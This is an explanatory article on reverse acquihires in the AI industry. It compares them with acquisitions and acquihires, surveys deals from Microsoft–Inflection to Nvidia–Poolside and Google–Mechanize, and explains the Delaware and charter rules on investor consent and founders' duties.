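# Takeover offers, reverse acquihires and founders' power to sell an AI lab

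## What is a reverse acquihire, and how does it differ from buying a company?

A reverse acquihire is a deal in which a large company hires a startup's founders or key staff and licenses its technology without buying the startup. The startup remains a separate company with its own shareholders, usually under new management and with far fewer engineers. These deals became common in artificial intelligence after March 2024, when Microsoft hired Inflection AI's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and almost all the chatbot developer's staff. Microsoft paid about $650 million, according to *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026), a survey of such deals in the Harvard Business Law Review. Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia later made similar deals. The largest so far, Nvidia's with the chip designer Groq, cost a reported $20 billion.

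The term "reverse acquihire" comes from "acquihire", the purchase of a whole company mainly to get its staff. The two can feel much alike to the engineers who change employers, but they differ a good deal for everyone else with a stake in the startup, because a sale of shares triggers rights that a job offer does not.

### Who owns a startup

A venture-funded startup has two main classes of stock. Founders and employees mostly hold common stock. Investors, chiefly venture capital funds, buy preferred stock, which carries extra rights, in successive funding rounds (seed, Series A, Series B and so on). Employees usually receive options, which let them buy common stock later at a fixed price. The options vest, meaning that employees earn them by staying, typically over four years, so an employee who leaves after two keeps about half. Founders' shares often vest in the same way.

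The extra right that matters most in a sale is the liquidation preference, which gives investors a set amount before common stockholders receive anything. Hutchinson gives the standard as 1x, meaning the sum invested. In an invented example, investors put $100 million into a startup for a quarter of the shares and, as is common, must choose between the preference and their quarter of the sale price. If the company sells for $80 million, the investors take all of it. At $200 million, they take their $100 million back, since a quarter of the price would be only $50 million, and the common stockholders divide the rest. Above $400 million, a quarter of the price is worth more than the preference, so the investors convert to common stock. At $1 billion, they receive $250 million.

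The preference applies only when the company is sold or liquidated, or when something happens that its charter treats as a sale. Lawyers call this last category a deemed liquidation event, and it usually includes mergers and disposals of substantially all the company's assets.

Control is divided differently from money. The board of directors, where founders and investors both hold seats, appoints the chief executive and approves large contracts. Preferred stockholders normally also have protective provisions, which are charter terms that let them veto listed actions such as a sale. Some founders keep control through supervoting shares, which carry more than one vote each. A drag-along right requires minority stockholders to join a sale that specified parties have approved.

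An AI lab may be a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. Many labs have also promised in charters, policies or pledges to develop AI safely. This stated safety mission binds at most the company that adopted it, so it no longer applies to the company's engineers once they move to a new employer.

### Three ways to get a team

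In a full acquisition, the buyer and the startup sign a merger or purchase agreement, and the buyer ends up with the shares. The buyer gets everything in the company, including its code, customers, staff, debts and lawsuits. The money goes to the stockholders in the order the charter sets, whether they are engineers, investors or former employees. The startup's board must approve the deal, its stockholders must vote for it or consent to it, and the preferred stockholders can usually block it.

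For deals above a certain size, the parties must also make an HSR filing, the advance notice required by the US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, and wait before closing. The antitrust agencies keep that filing confidential, but a merger also creates a public record, a certificate filed with the startup's home state. Companies still buy startups this way. In November 2026, for example, Meta bought Conductor, whose app runs several AI coding agents in parallel (Dina, 2026, *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*).

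An acquihire takes much the same legal steps as an ordinary acquisition, but its purpose is to hire the company's staff. Cooley GO, the law firm Cooley's guide for startups, describes a purchase of stock or assets in which most of the price goes into employee packages. Buyers often calculate the price per engineer, from a few hundred thousand dollars to two million. The board and stockholders must still approve the deal. Cooley GO's companion guide for buyers warns that investors tend to see an acquihire as a disappointment, because in many of these deals they recover less than they put in. The Venture Capital Review points out that the buyer can also inherit liabilities it would have avoided by simply hiring people. Most acquihires are too small to need an HSR filing, according to *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, a policy paper from the American Action Forum.

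A reverse acquihire replaces the purchase agreement with a set of contracts. *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?*, from the antitrust newsletter Competition on the Merits, describes what these usually include. The buyer hires the team and structures their pay to encourage them to stay. It also licenses the startup's intellectual property, generally on a non-exclusive basis so the startup can still license the same technology to others. The startup waives its right to sue over the poaching. In the Inflection deal, Microsoft paid $620 million for the license and $30 million for the waiver. The buyer takes either no shares or a minority stake, as Meta did in 2025 when it took 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling company.

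The buyer therefore makes two kinds of payment. Salaries, bonuses and stock in the buyer go directly to the people who move. The license fee goes to the startup, which can pass it on to stockholders as a dividend or by buying back their shares. If a buyer spent $1 billion on the invented startup in a full acquisition, the investors would receive $250 million. In a reverse acquihire, the buyer might instead put $700 million into pay packages and $300 million into the license. If the startup then paid out the whole fee in proportion to shareholdings, the investors would get $75 million, less than they put in. Investors have mostly done better than that in real deals, but Hutchinson finds that they and the employees left behind generally receive far less than they would have in a full purchase.

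The two deals also depend on different people's consent. Enough votes can carry a full acquisition over a founder's objection, but in a reverse acquihire each founder and engineer decides individually whether to take the job. The startup must still agree to the license and the waiver, but its preferred stockholders may have no veto because, as Hutchinson observes, the standard clauses cover acquisitions and a reverse acquihire is not formally an acquisition.

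A reverse acquihire also requires no HSR filing, since the rules apply to purchases of voting securities or assets. The agencies can still investigate and sue, as Competition on the Merits notes. With no merger agreement and no filing, outsiders often learn the terms from leaks. For example, the price of Nvidia's August 2026 deal with Poolside, a developer of coding models, became public through a letter the startup had sent its investors, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (2026).

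Hutchinson says that a buyer who wants the people also pays for a license because the fee buys off legal claims investors might otherwise bring against founders and directors for neglecting their duties. Competition on the Merits gives a more practical reason, which is that much of what the team knows is in code and tools that the startup owns. Hutchinson's explanation seems to fit Google's 2024 deal with the chatbot company Character.AI, since people working on AI at Google told the Wall Street Journal that they did not know what Google would do with the technology it had licensed. It fits Poolside's deal with Nvidia less well, because Poolside licensed a working system for building models and its three founders did not leave.

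### From the acquihires of the 2010s to the AI deals

The standard account of the older deals is *Acqui-hiring* (2013), by the law professors Coyle and Polsky, who interviewed entrepreneurs, investors, buyers' representatives and lawyers in Silicon Valley. California law lets employees change jobs easily and does not generally enforce non-compete agreements, so Google or Facebook could have made the engineers an offer. Coyle and Polsky wanted to explain why buyers went to the expense of acquiring the company instead.

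Their answer rests mainly on social norms, as Coyle explained in an interview, Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of "Acqui-hires"* (2012). Engineers who simply quit would leave their investors with nothing and damage the reputation they would need for their next startup. They would also look disloyal to people who had believed in the idea. And selling a company to Google gave them a far better story to tell other people than quitting did.

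*Attack of the acqui-hires* (Primack, 2012) reported from the same research that buyers had their own motives. They wanted to stay on good terms with venture capitalists who might later have something more valuable to sell. Buying shares also let them pay newcomers more than existing engineers without upsetting the pay scale. The courts played little part. One interviewee said, "VCs don't sue their founders. They keep a list."

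Tax treatment also encouraged these deals. According to the National Law Review, purchase price is generally taxed at the capital gains rate, while pay for employment is taxed as ordinary income. An engineer could therefore keep more of a payment for stock than of a signing bonus. But Polsky told Primack that the tax authorities had a strong argument for treating most of these payments as ordinary income, so the advantage seemed uncertain even then, and the norms explain more of the practice. Another legal scholar, Sawicki, addressed the same puzzle in *Buying Teams* by examining the value of a team that produces together.

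Coyle's interviewees had seen deals from $200,000 to $50 million, which are small by present standards, and one guessed that the median was $3 million to $6 million. The engineers' new stock vested over three or four years to keep them from leaving right away. Most of the startups would otherwise have shut down, so the acquihire let everyone save face.

The legal form of the AI deals was not wholly new. Cooley GO's guide, last reviewed in January 2022, already mentions a variant for buyers who want only the team, in which the buyer pays the company for a release and perhaps a defensive license to its intellectual property. From 2024, the deals involved a different kind of startup. Mechanize, which builds environments for training and testing AI agents, had about 35 people when Google opened talks on a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, according to Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person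 startup to catch up* (2026). That is over $40 million per employee, though the money would also pay for a license. Mechanize was not an obvious candidate for closure either, since it had raised $9.1 million earlier in the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026).

Some reverse acquihires have kept the earlier practice of returning investors' money. Coyle and Polsky found no fixed rule for dividing the price of an acquihire between engineers and investors, but they predicted that a norm of giving investors their money back would develop. Investors in Adept, a startup whose co-founders Amazon hired in June 2024, recovered the $414 million they had put in but made no profit.

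The expectation that all employees share in a successful exit has weakened. Siegel Singh (2026) argues in *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don’t Exit* that reverse acquihires break an unspoken contract with the staff who stay behind. Hutchinson attributes the change to the race for AI talent, in which buyers value speed more than goodwill.

### Rival names

Hutchinson calls these deals "pracquisitions" because they are practically acquisitions. She also records the names "pseudo-acquisition" and "HALO", for "hire and license out". She objects that people confuse them with acquihires, which work in a radically different way. An acquihire transfers the company and pays every shareholder as a shareholder. The term "reverse acquihire" invites the same confusion because it contains the root of "acquire", though nobody acquires the company. The American Action Forum, Siegel Singh and Competition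 on the Merits all still use it.

Admitting that a deal amounts to an acquisition makes it easier for investors and antitrust agencies to claim the rights that an acquisition gives them. Poolside told its investors that its deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire", though Nvidia was offering jobs to 109 Poolside employees.

### The main deals since March 2024

Many of the reported sums come from anonymous sources, including the roughly $100 million in Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026). Google made its $2.4 billion deal for the leaders of Windsurf, a maker of coding software, after the startup's talks with OpenAI failed, according to Improve the News' *Google Hires Windsurf Leaders in $2.4B Deal After OpenAI Talks Fail*.

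In August 2026, the price under discussion for Mechanize was $1.5 billion, but no final price has been confirmed. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) that Google had completed the deal by September and that more than ten engineers had moved to Google.

The most recent case looks more like the acquihires of 2012. Apple disclosed that it was hiring staff and licensing technology from Huxe, an audio startup that had recently shut down (Scott, 2026, *Apple (NASDAQ: AAPL) Acqui-Hires Team*). A founder hired through a deal can still leave the new employer. Noam Shazeer, whom Google hired from Character.AI in 2024, has since left for OpenAI (Nolan, 2026).

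| Date | Buyer | Startup | Reported sum | Did founders leave? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2024 | Microsoft | Inflection AI | $650m | Yes, including Mustafa Suleyman | Hutchinson |
| Jun 2024 | Amazon | Adept | Investors recovered $414m | Yes | Hutchinson |
| Aug 2024 | Google | Character.AI | $2.7bn | Yes, including Noam Shazeer | Hutchinson |
| 2024 | Amazon | Covariant | – | Yes, three co-founders | Competition on the Merits |
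| Jun 2025 | Meta | Scale AI | $14bn, for a 49% stake | Yes, Alexandr Wang | Hutchinson |
| Jul 2025 | Google | Windsurf | $2.4bn | Yes, including Varun Mohan | Improve the News |
| Sep 2025 | Nvidia | Enfabrica | Over $900m | Yes, Rochan Sankar | Hutchinson |
| Dec 2025 | Nvidia | Groq | $20bn | Yes, Jonathan Ross | The Next Web |
| May 2026 | Google | Contextual AI | About $100m | Yes, Douwe Kiela | Bloomberg |
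| Aug 2026 | Nvidia | Poolside | $6bn, plus $1bn invested | No | The Next Web |
| Aug–Sep 2026 | Google | Mechanize | $1.5bn discussed | Yes, including Tamay Besiroglu | IT之家 |
| Oct 2026 | Apple | Huxe | – | Apple hired staff | Scott |

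## How were the deals put together, from Inflection to Poolside?

In its March 2024 deal with Inflection, Microsoft offered jobs to nearly everyone at the startup, licensed the startup's technology, and got a waiver of legal claims over the hiring. Later buyers mostly kept the license and the job offers, sometimes added shares, and varied how much they paid for each. The companies have confirmed little about the terms on the record.

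### Inflection and Adept

The license accounted for $620 million of the $650 million and let Microsoft resell Inflection's technology, according to Hutchinson. The other $30 million paid for the waiver. A startup that loses almost all its staff to one company may have grounds to sue. It could claim that the buyer induced employees to break their contracts, or that founders recruited colleagues for another company while still directors of the startup. Those claims belong to the startup, so it can give them up for a price. Shareholders may have separate claims against the founders and directors. Hutchinson reports that Inflection's investors, who included Greylock and Dragoneer, also gave up their right to sue.

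Microsoft and Inflection both had good reason to settle the hiring, the waiver and the models at once. Microsoft risked a lawsuit over the hiring if it didn't get the waiver, and if it didn't get the team, it would have paid $620 million for models that nobody was left to improve. Inflection had the most bargaining power before its staff resigned, because afterwards it could offer only the models and the legal claims.

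Hutchinson takes the split between license and waiver from Kenn So's newsletter Generational, which published it in August 2024, five months after the deal. Inflection's chief operating officer confirmed only that the company was "wholly independent" and that Microsoft had no investment in it. The newsletter's figures for investors' returns add up to nearly $1.8 billion. If those figures are right, Microsoft's payment covered only part of what investors received, and the rest presumably came from cash Inflection had not yet spent.

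Amazon made a similar deal with Adept in June 2024. It licensed Adept's models and hired the co-founders and much of the core engineering team, while Adept continued under new management. TechCrunch reported the hiring on June 28, and Semafor reported on August 2 that investors would get their money back.

The $414 million that Adept's investors recovered is not necessarily what Amazon paid, though it is sometimes treated as the price. Amazon could have repaid the investors for less if Adept still had cash, and it must have paid more if part of the fee stayed in the company to keep it running. Either way, the investors only got their money back, which shows that a deal of this kind could go through without earning them a profit.

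### Character.AI

Google paid $2.7 billion in its August 2024 deal with Character.AI, about four times what Microsoft had paid for Inflection, but hired a much smaller share of the staff. It rehired Noam Shazeer, a co-founder, and hired several other key employees. Most of the staff stayed to run the chatbot service.

Investors in the startup also received about 2.5 times what they had put in, according to the newsletter that Hutchinson cites, and Google's deal funded the business that continued. The $2.7 billion covers the whole arrangement, so the comparable Microsoft figure is $650 million, not the $620 million license fee alone.

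Character.AI kept its customers, so it could hardly have granted an exclusive license, which would have stopped it from running its own service unless the contract made an exception. Google's license was non-exclusive, according to a list of Google's earlier deals in 鞭牛士's *谷歌可能以超15亿美元价格收购AI编码代理公司Mechanize* (2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's reporting.

Hutchinson is skeptical of such licenses. The startup can in principle sell the same technology to others, which helps when dealing with regulators, but she argues that the technology is worth much less once the founding engineers have left. Her objection seems strongest for a startup like Inflection or Adept, where almost everyone who could build the next model had left. It seems weaker for a chatbot service, which can run for some time on its existing models or on another company's.

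### Windsurf's two offers

Windsurf had two offers of different kinds. OpenAI wanted to buy the whole company for roughly $3 billion. Press reports attributed the trouble with that purchase to Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, which had a contractual right to use OpenAI's technology. Microsoft sells GitHub Copilot, which competes with Windsurf's coding assistant. The purchase would have made Windsurf's code OpenAI's property, so Microsoft could have asked for access to it. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly failed to agree on an exception.

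A startup negotiating a sale usually promises the buyer a period of exclusivity, during which it will not negotiate with anyone else. OpenAI's period ended without a completed purchase, which left Windsurf free to sign with Google. Dotan and Newcomer (2025) recount in *Windsurf's Double Deal Marks a New Frontier for M&A* that news of the failed sale and of the Google deal came out on the same day, Friday, July 11, 2025. Google would pay about $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's founders and engineers and take a license. It is hard to believe that anyone negotiated a contract of that size in a day. Perhaps the exclusivity had lapsed some time earlier, or Google had its terms ready and waited.

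Google itself announced the hiring, but the license terms are less well documented. Newsio's *Google hires Windsurf CEO Varun Mohan, others in latest AI talent deal* (2025) relies on one unnamed person for the statement that Google took a non-exclusive license to certain Windsurf technology and bought no shares.

Google's $2.4 billion bought less than OpenAI's $3 billion would have. OpenAI would have acquired the whole company, including its customers and the employees Google did not want. Google left those with Windsurf, which the coding startup Cognition bought the following Monday. Any comparison of the two offers would therefore have to add Cognition's price to Google's.

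Dotan and Newcomer conclude from the timing that by mid-2025 the attraction of these deals was speed. Mark Zuckerberg was recruiting AI researchers for Meta at enormous salaries, and his rivals thought they had to act quickly. Dotan and Newcomer cite a report in The Information that the Windsurf team was already set up at Google a few days after the announcement. They accept the usual explanation for the Inflection, Adept and Character.AI deals, which is that Microsoft, Amazon and Google feared Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and took a hard line on mergers.

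The time saved comes from having no gap between signing and closing. In a merger that needs antitrust clearance, much of the contract concerns what happens during that gap. Hutchinson lists some of the terms that lawyers negotiate:

- covenants on how hard the buyer must work to win approval
- fees that one side owes if the deal collapses
- a date after which either side may walk away
- "ticking fees", which compensate the seller for delay.

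Significant merger investigations now take nearly a year on average, according to research that Hutchinson cites. She also gives the example of Penguin Random House, which agreed in 2020 to buy a rival publisher for $2.2 billion. A court blocked the purchase nearly two years later, and Penguin owed a $200 million fee because the deal failed. An AI startup's models can become obsolete in two years.

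The timing partly supports Dotan and Newcomer, because buyers were still using the structure in the Windsurf deal, after Khan had left the commission. But speed and antitrust are hard to separate, because much of the delay that buyers want to avoid comes from antitrust review. A buyer with no fear of losing a case might still choose a license to avoid the wait.

A senior Silicon Valley lawyer gave Dotan and Newcomer another reason, unrelated to regulators. The buyer gets the know-how without taking on the "incompatible, lower grade technology" that comes with the company. Buyers have always liked to pick the assets they want, but Dotan and Newcomer point out that the owners of a successful firm do not usually let them. Owners now seem willing if the license fee is large enough.

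### Meta's 49% of Scale AI

A month before Google's deal with Windsurf, Meta made a different kind of deal with Scale AI. It bought 49% of the company's shares for about $14 billion, which implies a value of nearly $29 billion for the whole company. Alexandr Wang, Scale's chief executive, moved to Meta and was leading a new team there within weeks of the announcement, according to Dotan and Newcomer.

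Hutchinson calls this version of the deal friendlier to Scale's investors, because a buyer that owns nearly half of the startup has a reason to care what happens to it. If losing Wang cut Scale's value by $1 billion, Meta would bear $490 million of the loss. Microsoft owned nothing in Inflection, so it would have borne none of a similar loss there.

Even with the stake, a conflict of interest remains. Meta would still gain from hiring Wang if his work was worth more to it than $490 million, although the other shareholders would lose $510 million and get none of the benefit of his work there. Those shareholders do better than in a deal without a stake mainly because the buyer has just put a high price on their shares.

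Meta also kept its stake in Scale just below a majority, at 49%. Scale remained a separate company with other owners. The $14 billion Meta paid was for shares and included no license fee, so it is a poor guide to what Meta thought Wang and his colleagues were worth.

### Nvidia's deals with Enfabrica and Groq

According to The Next Web, Nvidia's pattern is to buy a non-exclusive license from a startup, hire staff and take a stake, while the startup keeps operating. Nvidia first did this with the hardware startup Enfabrica in September 2025, for about $900 million.

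In December 2025 Nvidia made a far larger deal with Groq, whose chips run AI models after training. The reported $20 billion is about thirty times what Microsoft paid for Inflection. Accounts differ on how many people Nvidia hired. The Next Web writes that Nvidia took Groq's top engineers and that Groq then appointed new leaders. Bloomberg, as relayed by 杨 in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工*, reports that Nvidia hired the great majority of the staff as well as the founders. The difference matters because a company can replace a few leading engineers but has to start again if it loses most of its staff.

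Nvidia's stake in Groq also seems to have come later than the pattern suggests. The Next Web reports that Nvidia invested in a $350 million funding round, which Groq had closed by August 2026, about eight months after the license. That round valued the remaining company at $3.5 billion.

| Startup | Date | Reported fee | Who moved | Nvidia's investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enfabrica | Sep 2025 | About $900m | Rochan Sankar and other staff | A stake |
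| Groq | Dec 2025 | $20bn | Jonathan Ross and top engineers (The Next Web) or most staff (杨) | Joined a $350m round in 2026 |
| Poolside | Aug 2026 | $6bn | Offers to 109 staff; founders stay | $1bn |

### Poolside

Nvidia owned shares in Poolside before it bought the license. It had joined the startup's $500 million Series B round in October 2024 (Çıtak, 2025, *Nvidia may pour $1 billion into Poolside as part of $2B mega-round*). A year later Poolside was trying to raise $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, and Bloomberg reported that Nvidia would invest at least $500 million and perhaps as much as $1 billion.

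That round failed. Poolside's founders later told shareholders in a letter that they had needed $2 billion within six weeks to secure a large cluster of AI chips, but missed the deadline and lost the cluster. *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수* (권, 2026) reports this, citing the Wall Street Journal's coverage of the letter.

The August 2026 deal has two financial parts, which 杨 describes as separate arrangements. One is the $6 billion license, and Poolside plans to distribute that money to its investors by the end of 2027. The other is Nvidia's $1 billion investment, at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money. In October 2025, Nvidia was considering investing up to $1 billion at the same valuation. It looks as if Nvidia made that investment and bought a license alongside it.

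On those terms, the $1 billion buys about 7.7% of Poolside, which is worth $13 billion including the new money. Nvidia's total stake will be larger if it has kept its earlier shares, but still far below Meta's 49% of Scale.

Poolside's $12 billion valuation excludes the license fee, so on paper the company is worth twice what Nvidia paid for the license, even after offering Nvidia 109 of its people. At Groq, the fee was nearly six times the later value of the remaining company. Poolside may have kept more of what made it valuable, starting with its founders. But Nvidia agreed to the $12 billion price while it was also buying the license and recruiting the staff, and nobody outside the deal has tested that price, as a new investor leading a funding round would.

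Accounts also differ on what Nvidia licensed. 杨 writes that it licensed Poolside's AI models. The Next Web and Hemmadi (2026), in *Nvidia to pay US$6B to Inovia-backed Poolside AI to license tech*, describe a license to the software Poolside used to build them, which Hemmadi identifies as Model Factory. The second version is more convincing because it comes from the investor letter. It also makes better commercial sense, since a finished coding model can fall behind within months, but Nvidia could keep using a system for producing new ones. Nvidia already builds its own models, and 권 reports that the Poolside engineers will work on Nemotron, its family of open-weight models, which anyone may download and run.

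The price of this deal is better sourced than most. The newsletter Newcomer obtained the letter, and Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal reported matching sums, citing people familiar with the deal. The letter is good evidence for the figures because a company that misstates a $6 billion payment to its own shareholders risks a lawsuit. Hemmadi reported that Poolside did not respond to a request for comment.

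### Is Poolside's deal a reverse acquihire?

Poolside granted a license, and nobody bought the company. Since the founders are staying, the deal counts as a reverse acquihire only if the 109 people are key staff.

The hires are probably central to the deal. Nvidia is offering 109 people jobs working on its own models, and a system for building models is much easier to use with the help of the people who built it. Some may decline, though, and if many did, Nvidia would be left with an expensive software license and a small stake.

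Poolside said the deal was neither an acquisition nor an acquihire. Both involve buying the company, so the statement could be true even if the deal was a reverse acquihire.

There is also a reasonable case that Poolside's deal differs from the earlier ones, in which the founders left. On this view, their departure caused most of the damage to those startups, which lost the people who had raised the money and set the direction. The founders were also negotiating their own next jobs, which gave them a personal interest in the deal that the other shareholders did not share. Eiso Kant, Poolside's chief executive, and the other founders still run the company and remain shareholders. They are more like owners who sell a technology to a large customer and let the customer recruit the team that knows how to use it.

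On balance, the deal fits the definition, but it is a borderline case. It shows that founders can license a lab's technology and release much of its technical staff without taking jobs with the buyer. In the Inflection, Adept and Groq deals, the buyers also wanted the founders and hired them.

### Google's deals of 2026 and the end of the Mechanize talks

Google kept using the method for some startups much smaller than Character.AI. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind goes on acquisition spree with three AI deals* reports that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, took a non-exclusive license from Hume AI, which builds models that recognize emotion in voices, and hired its chief executive, Alan Cowen, and about seven engineers. In the same week, DeepMind bought Common Sense Machines, a startup of about twelve people that turns flat images into 3D objects.

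Google bought Common Sense Machines, which brought it about a dozen people, but used a license to hire about eight from another startup, so the number of people does not explain the choice. A likelier reason is that the whole Common Sense Machines team was joining DeepMind, which left nobody to run a separate company. Its last valuation was also only $15 million, so buying it outright would be cheap and unlikely to need an HSR filing.

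In May 2026 DeepMind hired more than 20 researchers from Contextual AI, including its co-founder and chief executive Douwe Kiela, and licensed the company's technology. Bloomberg put the payment at roughly $100 million, citing several unnamed people. Reuters, as relayed in Benzinga's *Google DeepMind pays up to $90 million to hire Contextual AI talent*, cited a single source for a range of $80 million to $90 million. Two reputable news agencies reporting on the same day thus differed by at least 10%. Prices for deals with only one report are probably at least as uncertain. Both estimates are close to the $80 million that Contextual raised in its 2024 Series A round.

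Business Insider first reported the Mechanize talks on August 5, 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The price under discussion was more than $1.5 billion, about three times the $500 million valuation at which Mechanize had raised money earlier that year. According to 鞭牛士's account of the report, only one of the sources described the non-exclusive license and said that the people Google might hire would work on evaluating and developing models. The terms could still change, and both companies declined to comment. SiliconANGLE and other outlets repeated the story but relied on Business Insider, so their articles are not independent confirmation.

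IT之家, citing a second Business Insider report, reported on September 12 that the talks had ended in a deal. The best evidence is the LinkedIn profile of Tamay Besiroglu, Mechanize's co-founder and former chief executive, where he lists himself as having joined DeepMind in August. Most of the engineers who went with him specialized in mid-training, a stage between a model's initial training and its final tuning. Mechanize has a new chief executive and expects to continue its other business. If the profile is accurate, Besiroglu had changed employers less than four weeks after the talks became public.

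IT之家 states that the financial terms are now public, but the only figure it gives is the $1.5 billion from the earlier talks, so it may have mistranslated a statement that the terms were not public. The September account also does not establish whether Google signed the license on the terms that Business Insider's source had described.

If Google did pay $1.5 billion, and about a dozen people moved, it paid more than $100 million per person. Three months earlier, it had paid less than $5 million per researcher at Contextual AI. Technology must account for part of the difference, since Google wanted Mechanize's training environments to improve its coding models. But the gap is so wide that the price per engineer, which buyers used to value the older acquihires, is no longer a useful guide to what a startup like Mechanize will sell for.

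## Whose agreement does a founder need to sell a lab, and can anyone force a sale?

To sell a typical US startup, a founder needs approval from the board, the holders of most of the voting stock and usually the investors who hold preferred stock. A founder doesn't need anyone's permission to leave for a job at Google. Investors can sometimes force a founder to sell shares, but they cannot force anyone to work for the buyer.

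### Mergers and sales of assets

Most venture-funded startups are Delaware corporations, whatever state they operate in. Delaware's General Corporation Law sets the basic rules for a sale, and a company's charter can add to them.

Under Section 251 of that law, the board must first adopt a merger agreement and declare it advisable, and then the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it. Stockholders in a private company can usually sign a written consent instead of meeting, so a founder with 51% of the votes can give that approval in a day. But stockholders cannot start a merger themselves, because they have nothing to vote on until the board has adopted an agreement.

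A company can also sell its assets while its stockholders keep their shares. Section 271 requires board approval and the same majority vote when a company sells, leases or exchanges "all or substantially all" of its assets. In a case about the display company Stream TV, the Delaware courts traced the rule to a 1917 statute, which confirmed that directors of a solvent company could sell all its assets if the stockholders approved. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision in 2022 and enforced a term in Stream's charter that gave the founders' class of shares its own vote on such a transfer.

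No fixed percentage defines "substantially all". Under the test from *Gimbel v. Signal Companies* (1974), stockholders get a vote if the assets are quantitatively vital to the company's operation and the sale is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's existence and purpose. The court held that stockholders had no right to vote on Signal's $480 million sale of its oil business, which made up about a quarter of the conglomerate's assets. An AI lab owns little besides its models, code and computing equipment, so an outright sale of the models and code would very likely meet the test.

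According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, preferred stockholders can usually veto a sale through their protective provisions, even when most directors and the holders of most voting shares favor it. These provisions usually require consent from a majority of the preferred stock, so a single fund that owns most of it can give or refuse that consent alone.

Many startups base their charters on a template from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the investors' trade body. The template, *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* (September 2023 version), requires the preferred holders' consent for any merger or deemed liquidation event. An optional phrase makes any such deal void without that consent. Lawyers added the phrase after a 2010 case in which a company issued notes in breach of an investor's consent right. The judge left the notes in place because money could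 compensate the investor.

The template also lets preferred holders take their money out after a sale of assets. If the company has not dissolved within 90 days, they can require it to use the proceeds to buy back their shares on the 150th day, at the price set by their liquidation preference.

### Why a license and some resignations may need no vote

A reverse acquihire involves no merger, and the startup still owns all its technology after granting a non-exclusive license. That makes it hard to argue that the company has sold substantially all its assets under section 271. The engineers are not assets in this sense because the company does not own them.

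The usual charter wording supports the same conclusion. The NVCA template counts the "sale, lease, transfer, exclusive license or other disposition" of substantially all assets as a deemed liquidation event. Because it specifies exclusive licenses, it seems to leave out non-exclusive ones. An investor could argue that a license, a mass hiring and a waiver signed together amount to an "other disposition", especially as the template covers a "series of related transactions".

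That argument is hard to make because Delaware judges read preferred stockholders' rights narrowly. In *Benchmark v. Vague* (2002), a venture firm had a veto over changes that would harm its preferred stock. The company made the changes through a merger, and the court refused to block the merger because the veto did not clearly cover mergers. The NVCA template now names mergers and several similar maneuvers for this reason.

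A specific clause can give an investor a lot of power. The law firm Morris James describes a case in which an oil-shale company needed the consent of an investor, Xerion, to change its business plan. The company moved from one technology in Utah to a similar one in Jordan, and the court held that this change had required Xerion's consent. By that reasoning, a veto over changes of business might well cover a deal that turned a model developer into a consulting firm.

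The staff can leave because section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids most non-compete agreements. The main exception lets people who sell their business promise the buyer not to compete with it. Cooley's *Key M&A Trends and Legal Developments*, slides from a seminar for lawyers, lists enforceable non-competes among the advantages of buying the whole company.

Founders can leave, but they have no right to take the code with them. Cooley warns that without a license and a promise not to sue, the new hires could face trade-secret or copyright claims from the remaining company, or from a rival that later buys its assets. The board can therefore refuse to sign the deal. A founder who then leaves anyway goes without the technology and may face claims over recruiting colleagues, which a waiver would have settled.

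### Vetoes that investors may already have

Investors may have other rights that cover these deals, though Hutchinson is right that the standard veto over a sale does not. The NVCA also publishes a template for the contract between a startup and its investors. Under an optional section, the company needs approval from the directors elected by the preferred stockholders before it licenses material technology, except in connection with ordinary product sales or licenses (NVCA, 2024). That exception probably would not cover Microsoft's license from Inflection.

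This approval right is a weaker protection than a stockholder veto, because a stockholder can generally vote out of self-interest, whereas a director appointed by a venture fund owes duties to the company and all its stockholders. The remedy is also weaker because the right is in a contract rather than the charter. The same section requires those directors' approval for changes to executives' pay, but this covers only what the startup pays them, not what Google offers them.

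Some companies give preferred stockholders a say over licensing. One charter in US securities filings requires their consent for any license of intellectual property other than a non-exclusive license in the ordinary course of business. Another requires it for licenses of material intellectual property outside the ordinary course. Either provision would probably have covered a deal like Inflection's. The idea is older than the AI deals. Holloway's *Protective Provisions*, part of a guide for founders, explains it partly as a defense against an entrepreneur who licenses a startup's technology to a second company they own outright.

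Investors also have some control over how a license fee is paid out. Under the NVCA charter, a company needs the preferred holders' consent for most dividends and share buybacks, so founders and employees who want their part of the fee have a reason to keep investors content. This requirement doesn't apply to pay packages from the buyer.

### What still constrains the founder

Directors and officers owe the company duties of care and loyalty. The duty of loyalty is harder to satisfy in a reverse acquihire, because the founder often negotiates both the startup's license fee and a personal pay package with the same buyer.

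Suppose the founder owns 20% of the startup and the buyer moves $100 million from the fee into the founder's package. If the company pays out the whole fee in proportion to shareholdings, the founder's share of the fee falls by $20 million, but the package grows by $100 million. The other stockholders lose $80 million between them.

Courts normally defer to a board's business decisions. But if a majority of the directors have a personal interest in a deal, they may have to prove that both the price and the process were fair, a standard that Delaware lawyers call entire fairness. Directors can meet this standard, but winning usually takes a long time. In the *Trados* case, directors appointed by venture investors approved a $60 million sale that left the common stockholders with nothing. In 2013, eight years after the sale, the court ruled for the directors because the common stock had been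 worthless anyway.

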